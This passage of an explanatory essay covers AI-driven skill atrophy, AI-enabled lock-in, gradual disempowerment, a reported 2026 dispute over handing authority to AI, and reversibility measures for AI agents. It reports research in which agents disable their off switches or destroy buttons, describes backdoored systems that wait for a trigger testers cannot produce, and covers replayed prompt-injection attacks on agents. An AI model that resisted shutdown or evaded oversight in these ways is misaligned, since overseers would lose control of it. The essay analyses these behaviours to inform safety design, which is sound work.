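dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, and α sets its speed. Learning slows as people delegate more, because they practise less, and it is faster for people who already have some skill. The small number ε, usually 0.01, makes it possible to relearn from nothing. The second term is forgetting, and β sets its speed. A separate equation makes delegation grow when the AI's ability, K, exceeds human skill, and when other people are delegating. Lost skill therefore slows relearning, much as damage in the poorer town slows repair.

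Park and colleagues simulated how the average skill of 100 people changed with AI capability, K. Skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and about 0.05 at 0.95. They called the sharp drop near 0.85 the "enrichment paradox" because a better AI leaves people less capable. They estimate K for real models by dividing a model's scores on professional tests by those of human experts. On that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025, so AI has already passed the 0.85 threshold.

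Nobody has observed this threshold in real people. It moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 as the settings change, and it appears only when the simulation includes random variation. Without that variation, the equations keep a stable, fully skilled state until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

They tested the model against 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it explained about 95% of the variation. But they used internet adoption in place of delegation to AI, and the data end before AI chatbots were in wide use. The scores also include no sudden collapse of skill or recovery from one, so they cannot confirm the model's predictions about either.

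The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. One can check this by setting D and the starting skill to zero. The time needed to regain half of full skill is then

t = [1/(α(1 + ε))] × ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)],

or about 4.6/α when ε is 0.01. With α = 0.013 a year, the value from the mathematics scores, that is about 350 years. But the same value would imply that children who start school knowing almost no mathematics need centuries to learn it. A rate that fits slow changes in national averages seems a poor guide to how fast people can learn from a teacher.

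Recovery would be much harder if the teachers were gone too. When Park and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time fell from 78 units to 28. They suggest that manuals, training programmes and apprenticeships help to keep ε high. A hospital that kept a few doctors in practice could probably retrain the others far sooner than one that had to start from textbooks.

The trap in the model also depends partly on people's choices. Someone who has delegated nearly everything keeps delegating because the AI is still better, so skill returns only if something makes them practise. In a simulation with K at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still had less than a third of full skill. Average skill rose above half only when the requirement reached 40%.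 The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight.

People may gain more than they lose by delegating, because they can spend the time they save on something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. When AI could do only one of them and people put all the saved time into the other, average skill rose slightly. When AI became good at both, both skills collapsed. Even then, a lost skill matters for recovery only if people might need it again. A hospital with a second, independent detection system might cope well if the first failed, even if its doctors had lost the skill.

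### Measuring capacity before a disaster

Governments could assess how well their societies would cope before anything goes wrong. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for risks from advanced AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework covers a country's *vulnerability*, meaning conditions such as poverty or poor public health that make harm worse. It also covers *coping capacity*, the resources the country could use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Finally, it includes *adaptive capacity*, the longer-term policies that reduce the danger, such as training more security specialists.

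A trial of the method on Australia, using public data, found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and the government's cybersecurity. It could not establish whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough and many of its sources only rank countries against one another. It gave no overall score.

Even a good score would measure only capacity before the disaster, and recovery also depends on how quickly damage erodes that capacity. Suppose a third town has a repair capacity of 10 − 0.25D. Before the storm it looks the same as the poorer town, since both can repair 10 units a year. But its limit is 24, so it recovers from the storm that ruins the poorer town. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures a single moment and suggest adding data over time.

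Dependence on AI could make some of the indicators misleading. One proposal is to use the number of people on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a rough guide to how many cybersecurity professionals a country has. If many of them can no longer work well without AI, the count will overstate how much they could do when an attack has disabled their AI tools. Park and colleagues recommend "fire drills" in which people work without AI for a while. A security team could also use a drill to measure this ability directly, by switching off its AI tools for a day and timing how long it takes to repair a test system.

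## Lock-in from advanced AI: when those able to reverse a change will not

A society can have the skills, money and tools to repair something and still never do so, because the people who control those resources prefer things as they are. On a small scale, a parks authority might keep its elephants for the tourists and let the woodland disappear, though the next director may reverse that policy. Some researchers think advanced AI could let people enforce such preferences for millions of years.

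### Lock-in and ordinary path dependence

Swedes drove on the left until September 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right overnight. Which side people drive on is *path-dependent*, meaning it depends on what people happened to choose earlier. Once most drivers keep left, nobody gains by switching alone. But the government could always have changed the rule for everyone.

*Lock-in* occurs when important features of a society stay fixed for a very long time. Ord's *The Precipice* defines it in terms of ability, as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) avoids this definition because it requires specifying which agents count and what options they have. That is hard when people have created some of the agents to dislike certain changes. An AI system built to defend a constitution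 might be able to repeal it but never do so.

They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the future locks in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance. For example, ten political systems might each have a 10% chance of governing the world in 10,000 years, until a treaty gives one of them a 95% chance. The treaty is then a lock-in event, whether the system survives because nobody can overthrow it or because nobody wants to.

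This definition therefore concerns what will happen rather than what anyone can do. Finnveden and colleagues admit a drawback: it treats a ruler's rash decision to make his own opinions permanent like the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to objections.

MacAskill also thinks a definition based on ability would miss the central cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he describes rulers who could change their society: "it's just that they won't". He sees no sharp line between lock-in and path dependence, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear before something counts as lock-in. He is interested in any effect that could easily have gone another way, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse. For instance, it might matter enormously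 whether the United States or China dominates the world after people build superintelligent AI, even if the winner's system of government later changes beyond recognition.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Regimes have fallen because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies spread new values, or soldiers changed sides. Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could build an institution without these weaknesses if they had *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. They assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

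The founders would start by recording what they want in more detail than writing can store. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought of gene editing, because they wrote down only a small part of their views. The founders could store a whole mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed many hard cases with them. Their successors could then ask it about new problems. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution meant.

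Digital copying can keep such a record exact. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and a machine compares the copies every year and restores the majority value. With three copies, the chance of losing the right value in a given year is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 billion, so the bit would very probably survive a million years. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would keep copies in many parts of the world and replace any it lost.

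It would also need AI systems that faithfully pursue the recorded goal. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system will do what its makers intend, a difficulty known as the *alignment problem*. Finnveden and colleagues think people could probably solve an easier version of it, given enough time. The systems would only need to be about as capable as a human, with values close to the founders'. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. If people fail to solve even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would not be a return to normal.

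A loyal system might still change as it learns about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree. If an argument reliably made the copies doubt the goal, the institution could keep that argument from all of them. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophy and perhaps technological progress.

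However, testing could miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it received a signal the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution would therefore also need tools for reading a system's internal computations.

Loyal AI systems would then run the police, the army and the administration, so no strike or mutiny could stop them. If necessary, the institution could assign one system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and three decades at the slower rate would cut the cost to about $3 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance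 would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving to settle space on their own.

Natural disasters are the remaining threat. Ord estimates the risk that one causes extinction or a permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate continued, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI-run institution should be much more likely to last that long, because disease would not affect it and nuclear power could keep it running while dust from an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption blocked the sun.

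### What could break it

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage, disasters and rivals solid. They are less sure that an institution could keep its AI systems loyal, because nobody can list every possible cause of drift. They are most confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

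A more powerful alien civilisation or the exhaustion of usable energy could end such an order, but both are probably billions of years away. A cyberattack is a more immediate danger. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some attacks might cause worldwide damage under centralised power but not in a divided world. Spare copies would give little protection, because copies of the same software share the same flaws.

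Competition might also prevent lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson has made this objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and Holden Karnofsky takes it seriously in *Weak point in “most important century”*. Karnofsky expects technology to remove many sources of change, including ageing and natural disasters, but sees no particular reason why it would stop governments from attacking one another. Competition could still end if the first country to build advanced AI gained an unbeatable lead, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack.

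If competition continued, the future might still be predictable, because the hardest-working and most aggressive beings could gradually fill the galaxy regardless of what anyone would have chosen. That would be a poor kind of freedom, and it would probably be hard to reverse.

Values might also change from within if every society that thinks hard enough about ethics reaches the same conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, in this case, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could hold on to other values. It is also unclear how much removing any single source of change would achieve. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

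Karnofsky and Finnveden et al. both argue that, over long enough periods, societies will tend to end up locked into a stable state, because an open society has a new chance to enter one every year. This tendency depends on how rarely societies leave that state. If the chance of entering lock-in is 1 in 1,000 a year and the chance of leaving is 1 in 100,000, a society will be locked in about 99% of the time over the long run. If both chances are 1 in 1,000, it will be locked in half the time.

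No existing institution has lasted nearly long enough to test the claim about millions of years, which rests on arguments about what engineers could build. Far less would need to go right for a regime to last 500 years using the same methods, and the difference between 500 years and millions would hardly matter to the people living under it.

### Would better tools make fewer changes permanent?

One hopeful reply is that advanced AI should leave fewer social changes permanent, because it will make people much better at repairing damage, and a more able agent can undo whatever a less able one can.

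The first part is plausible for physical damage. With cheap robots, the villagers of Kisarawe might have dug out their swamp themselves. Social changes are different because people or machines uphold them. To undo a dictatorship, someone has to get its police to stop obeying, and AI could make their obedience easier to secure as well as make resistance easier.

AI could also increase the world's total capacity for repair while reducing most people's share of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. Votes and boycotts also help, but this dependence may matter more. People easily overlook it because they have never lived without it.

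If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will depend less on people, even if no AI seizes power. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that kept human officials would fall behind its rivals. States funded by oil already tend to listen less to their citizens than states funded by taxing them, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same.

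The obvious remedies can make things worse. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, even if people remained comfortable for a while. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

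AI could make a general strike too weak to force a government to give in. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century. Suppose, crudely, that a strike by all of them would halt 60% of the economy, and that a government gives in when 30% of the economy stops. If AI reduces the workers' share to 20%, even a strike by every worker fails. The strikers might be richer than their grandparents and have brilliant AI assistants, but they have lost an option their grandparents had, so the rule about more able agents does not apply to them.

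Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedbacks that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the process. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a trend may branch or reverse. There are already signs of resistance. A survey cited by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, found that 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community.

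Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, and a forecast that ignores this is incomplete. But resistance should work best while governments still need the resisters' labour and taxes. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social processes that could shape the outcome, so the paper does not claim that societies always correct themselves.

People who keep every old option may still become less able to reverse a change if others can block them. Suppose a movement with strength *a* faces a government with strength *b*, and the movement's chance of success is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two are equally strong, that chance is 50%. If AI then makes the movement 10 times stronger and the government 100 times stronger, the chance falls to about 9%. It would stay at 50% if AI multiplied both strengths by the same amount.

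The hopeful reply also depends on people undoing a change when they can. The most capable future agents may be the ones who wanted the change. If so, they would be better able to keep it in place as their abilities improved.

### Ability and willingness

If a past government abolished elections and AI police enforce the ban, whether elections return depends on who commands the police and what those commanders want.

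| Who faces the ban | Able to restore elections? | Willing? | What might bring elections back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new parliament that commands the police | Yes | Yes | An ordinary vote |
| A ruler who commands the police | Yes | No | Persuasion, a bargain, or a successor with other views |
| Citizens under police surveillance | No | Yes | Outside help, or a flaw in the system |
| Citizens whom the regime designed to approve of it, also under surveillance | No | No | Very little, since they would not exploit a flaw |

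The ruler's country is recoverable, because the ruler could restore elections tomorrow. But even if millions of citizens want elections back, they may never get them if the only person able to restore them is unwilling.

MacAskill considers something like the designed citizens more likely than a population that secretly hates its rulers. Most future beings may be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and parents might one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could rely on everyone's approval wouldn't need to watch them. People might also choose their own preferences. A religious zealot could choose a faith that no evidence would shake, and would then never be willing to change.

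It is less clear whether the AI police are *able* to restore elections. They have the means and would succeed if they tried, but somebody built them never to want to. One reasonable test is whether an argument or new information could change their minds. If the institution resets every copy that begins to doubt, no plan that depends on changing their minds can succeed. It then seems fair to call them unable, even though each could physically open a polling station.

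A green lake raises none of these difficulties. Its mud releases phosphorus at the same rate whether or not the manager has announced a plan to treat it. If the first dose of alum fails, the manager can learn from the failure and try a larger dose the next year. When an attempt to change an institution fails, the institution may learn from it too, and can arrest the organisers, buy off their friends and close the loophole they used. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant AI institution to adapt in this way whenever it notices a mistake.

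A lake manager can treat σ, the behaviour of everyone else, as roughly fixed, but for someone who opposes an institution, σ depends on what that person plans to do. This greatly reduces the value of persistence. If ten independent attempts each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 89%. If every failure halves the chance of the next attempt, that figure falls to 35%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

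But unlike a physical obstacle such as mud, an institution has members whom people can talk to. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. An institution that can respond to a threat can usually respond to an argument or an offer too. The worrying case is an institution whose AI systems block every plan against it and never respond to reasons to stop.

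### Too late before anyone notices

People may lose the chance to prevent lock-in long before it happens. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the important date is the *point of no return*, when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to make much difference, rather than the day AI systems take over. For example, a government might buy an AI-run army in 2035 and lose control of it in 2045. If disbanding the army at any time after the purchase would have invited an invasion, the last good opportunity to prevent this was in 2035. The date also depends on who is acting, since an outside campaigner may run out of options years before a president does.

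MacAskill describes how a short hold on power could become permanent. A world government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks the point of no return might therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists. Finnveden and colleagues likewise note that rulers would not have to pay for everything, or even decide which values to preserve, at the start.

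Whether the rulers succeed depends on how quickly their risk of losing power shrinks. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. If the chance stays at 10% per period, they will eventually fall, but because each period is twice as long as the last, they would still have a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

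MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover, though this figure is a personal judgment. He has stronger evidence that people will try to entrench themselves, because rulers have often tried. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade, fought from 1209 to 1229, to eradicate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. By 1350 they had disappeared from Europe.

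### Lock-in that keeps other changes possible

Some lock-in could be good. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but can imagine welcoming permanent protection for human rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. A constitution that guaranteed free elections forever would take one decision away from future generations but leave most others open.

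Such an institution would need many of the same tools as a dictatorship, including loyal AI systems and enough force to stop anyone from seizing power. A mistake in its design could be very hard to correct. But if a society refused to lock anything in, someone with worse intentions might do it instead. Karnofsky suggests that an open future might last only if people deliberately protected it against lock-in and runaway competition.

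The case for taking advanced AI seriously doesn't depend on lock-in. Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history, and he admits that lock-in is one of the less developed parts of his argument. But even without lock-in, he thinks this century could be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by people to one run by something very different.

### The dispute of November 2026

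In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard in October. On 18 November he published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told the audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls governments and companies. He said people accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

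A week after the essay, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, on the views of some staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Unnamed sources said these employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing would be irrational once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

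Mills also cited remarks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in February. Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

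Amodei answered the same day. Castro reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing a society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

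Commentators disagree about the reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and calls the original report's framing uncharitable at best. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. In the remarks Mills quotes, Amodei favours AI control of some very important decisions, which is compatible with opposing AI government. The beliefs of unnamed employees are harder to check, and all the companies involved have commercial reasons to present themselves well.

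The distinction between tasks and government is sensible, but it may not hold up over time. A city that lets AI drive its buses can hire drivers again if some people can still drive. But a country could hand over its courts, police and army one task at a time, without ever voting to be governed by AI, and end up with nobody who could enforce a decision to take them back.

Mowshowitz argues that the companies' only workable alternative to a handover is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is somewhat more hopeful that people could stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, though he too expects people to lose control quickly on the current path.

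Some people who build these systems seem to have given up on preventing a handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes one person at a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would prefer something else but believes nobody can now stop superintelligence. He may be right, but Jedlička points out that some beliefs come true because people act on them. For example, a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If the people best placed to prevent a handover are sure it is coming, they have little reason to find out whether they could stop it.

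## Whose ability counts when an AI agent's action is called reversible

The worry about taking back control from AI already arises on a small scale when people give AI individual tasks. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software or machines, and companies let them edit files, send messages and change databases. One natural rule is to let an agent act without asking whenever somebody could undo the result. This rule needs a *reference agent*, the party whose ability to undo an action decides whether it counts as reversible. That party could be the AI agent, its user or the company that stores the data, and they often differ in what they can undo.

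### Robots that learned to clean up after themselves

In *reinforcement learning*, a program or robot learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A robot learning to clean glasses may break some, and one learning to push a puck may knock it out of reach. A person then has to reset the scene before training can continue, which is slow and expensive.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, reduced this work by training two policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to restore the starting position. Before each forward action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, this estimate is the probability that the reset will work. When it falls below a chosen minimum, the program cancels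 the action and the reset policy takes over. In a small simulated grid, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

The program cannot easily determine whether *any* policy could reset the scene, so it treats a state as irreversible once its own reset policy has failed a set number of times. A person then resets the scene by hand. By this standard, a puck on the floor is irreversible, although a lab assistant could pick it up in seconds.

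Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They measured how easily an agent can get from state x to state y with

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the policy π takes to get there, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes slow routes count for less. If γ is 1, R is simply the probability that the agent ever reaches y using its best policy. The simplest penalty for an action is then 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the state after the action and s′ is a baseline, such as the state if the agent had done nothing.

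This penalty has a flaw. Once the agent can no longer reach the baseline, the penalty is 1, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which averages the loss over every state x in the set of possible states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in a small world could still reach all ten states if it did nothing. Pushing a box into a corner makes six of them permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.6. Pushing it to the open side makes only the baseline state unreachable, so the penalty is 0.1. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases. In a simulated test of this kind, agents with the relative penalty took a slightly longer path that kept the box out of the corner, unlike agents with the simpler penalty.

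The maximum in R covers only the agent's own policies. In the experiments, the program also had to estimate R from its own moves. It first assumed that it could not get from any state to any other, and revised this as it found routes.

Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that judging reversibility takes a working knowledge of the physics of a place, which reinforcement learning agents usually lack. The research it describes, *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), instead trains a program to guess which of two events from past experience came first. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible action probably separates them. For example, a vase is always whole before it is broken, but a door can be open before or after it is closed.

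The method needs no human labels, but *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that it looks only at a fixed window of time, so it can miss a repair that takes longer. The estimate also depends on whose actions are in the program's records. If they contain only the program's own clumsy attempts, they will never show a broken vase being made whole, even if a restorer could mend it.

All three approaches thus use the AI agent as the reference agent. This suited Eysenbach and colleagues, who wanted to spare people the work of resetting a scene. As a measure of safety, it errs when the robot and its owner differ in ability. A clumsy robot will be too cautious because it treats many harmless changes as permanent, while a robot more skilled than its owner will treat some changes as minor that the owner could never undo.

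### A robot that can mend what it breaks

Suppose a household robot can save time by taking a shortcut that breaks its owner's radio. The robot could rebuild the radio with probability 0.9, and the owner could not rebuild it at all. With γ = 1, the simple penalty is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when measured by the robot's ability and 1 − 0 = 1 when measured by the owner's. If the time saved is worth 0.5 on the same scale, the robot breaks the radio under the first measure and avoids the radio under the second. A later robot that can rebuild 99% of radios would face a penalty of 0.01 under the first measure, even though the owner still could not rebuild the radio.

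The robot's ability to make repairs is a poor guide to what happens if the robot fails. Suppose it is faulty on 1% of days. When faulty, it breaks the radio on half of those days and cannot repair anything. When working, it breaks the radio by accident on one day in a thousand. Over 100,000 days, it breaks the radio on 500 days when it is faulty and about 99 when it is working. So when the owner finds a broken radio, the robot is faulty about 83% of the time. The chance that it can rebuild the radio is about 15%, so the penalty should be 0.85.

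The owner may also switch off a robot that has started breaking things, and then lose the help that made the damage look minor. A measure that counts the robot's help can therefore make shutting it down look harmful. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent could disable its off switch to avoid being stopped before it reached its goal. Some versions of relative reachability did not prevent this, because they penalised only losses of reachability and staying switched on causes none.

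R measures only what the robot can do, so even a working robot might never rebuild the radio if its designers gave it the wrong goal. The ruler who could restore elections but prefers not to is a similar case.

Counting only the owner's ability would also discourage useful repairs. A robot that repairs radios has to take them apart first, and most owners could not put them back together, so opening the case would already incur a penalty of 1. People accept similar dependence on surgeons. Asking the robot for help is also one of the owner's own plans, so the owner's true chance of getting the radio back is 0.9 multiplied by the chance that the robot is still working and does as it is told.

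Whether help should count seems to depend on whether it would survive the failure in question. If a repair shop in town can rebuild 80% of such radios, the penalty for breaking one is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 when the robot is faulty. When judging the danger from a particular robot, it is safer to leave out that robot's own help, or to count it only at the rate expected after a fault. There is much less reason to leave it out when judging the damage from a burglar or a storm.

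### Measuring what people can still do

Another approach is to give the AI system the aim of preserving people's abilities. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power roughly by counting the goals that person could achieve. In their formula,

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

V(g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g if they try, and the sum covers a wide range of goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable outcomes count for more. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

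The system does not need information about what anyone wants. In a small simulated test, a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being given the person's target square.

Heitzig and Potham also combine different people's power in a way that protects those who have little. Taking away one person's last choice between two options lowers the total more than giving any amount of power to someone who already has at least one bit could raise it. So a group's great skill at repair would not make up for leaving one person with no choices. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds on the same framework. It adds up each person's ability to attain goals, then combines the results across people and over time.

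The measure makes the system hesitate before irreversible actions, because acting removes the person's ability to change their mind. In a simple model in which people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before it obeys.

The new measure changes whose goals count, but V(g) still includes any help the robot expects to give. Suppose the radio's owner might want it either to work tomorrow or not to work. With an intact radio, the owner can have either for certain, which is 1 bit. If the robot breaks it but would rebuild it on request with probability 0.9, the owner still has log₂(0.9² + 1²) = 0.86 bits. Without the robot's help, the owner of the broken radio has log₂(0 + 1) = 0 bits. If the robot has a 20% chance of failing before the repair, the owner has 0.60 bits. The new measure is therefore as sensitive to the robot's reliability as the old one.

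Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that, in their model, a robot that can disable its own "destroy" button will usually do so, because a destroyed robot cannot help anybody. If it considers itself very useful, it might even disable its pause button. The model assumes that people plan cautiously, as if the robot might take the worst action its promises allow. This gives the robot a reason to make clear promises, but the power calculation still counts the help it expects to give. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even reducing people's power. This seems the right kind of correction, because it includes the failure people worry about in the calculation. Somebody still has to choose the chance of failure, and a robot that estimated it for itself might be too optimistic.

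### Five classes of action

Current AI agents mostly act through software tools, so a mistake is more likely to damage a database than a physical object. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts these tool actions into five classes and suggests a rule for each.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act without asking |
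| R1, restorable | The principal puts back a recorded earlier state that nobody outside has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act without approval |

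Every class is relative to a *principal*, the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools are under assessment. Suppose an agent can overwrite a shared file but only an administrator can open the backups. Overwriting it is R1 for the administrator and R3 for the agent. (Their term "compensable" also covers cases that would count as recovery if the target were wide enough, such as a refund minus a small fee.)

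Exact restoration has three conditions. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state, the principal must already be able to write it back without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might satisfy the first condition but would not give an agent permission to restore anything.

Disclosure is in class R4 because of the third condition. An agent can delete a private document it has posted, but it cannot make readers forget what they saw.

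Waghmare and Sufi classed 536 tools in a registry, drafting and checking the entries with AI assistance. They classed 333 tools as R0 and 115 as R4. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools classed as restorable in the registry, but Sufi gave that class to only two tools. The differences came partly from assumptions about who can perform the recovery, whether outsiders might notice the change, and whether to include possible failures.

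This result suggests that naming a principal in a definition is not enough if people applying it still make different assumptions about what that principal can do. It does not measure the registry's accuracy. Sufi helped write the classes and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the review was not independent. The sample also contained a much smaller share of harmless tools than the full registry.

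### What an approval rule catches

To see how the classes might work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on an older AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, researchers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action in 29 of them. Their rule would have required approval for all 29 actions. A simpler rule, which requires approval before an agent changes anything but not before it reads, would have caught 18.

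All 11 extra cases depend on how the new rule treats opening a web page. The address can carry information to whoever runs the site, so once an agent has read data, the rule treats opening an unapproved address as a possible disclosure. If it treats opening pages as ordinary reading, it catches 18 attacks, the same number as the simpler rule.

Across 1,209 ordinary recorded runs, the extra protection would have added only nine approval requests, with 1,904 under the new rule against 1,895 under the simpler one. Both rules average about 1.6 requests per run, though, and people who see that many might start approving them without looking. A replay cannot test this, because nobody had to answer the requests.

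### When one person's undo erases another's work

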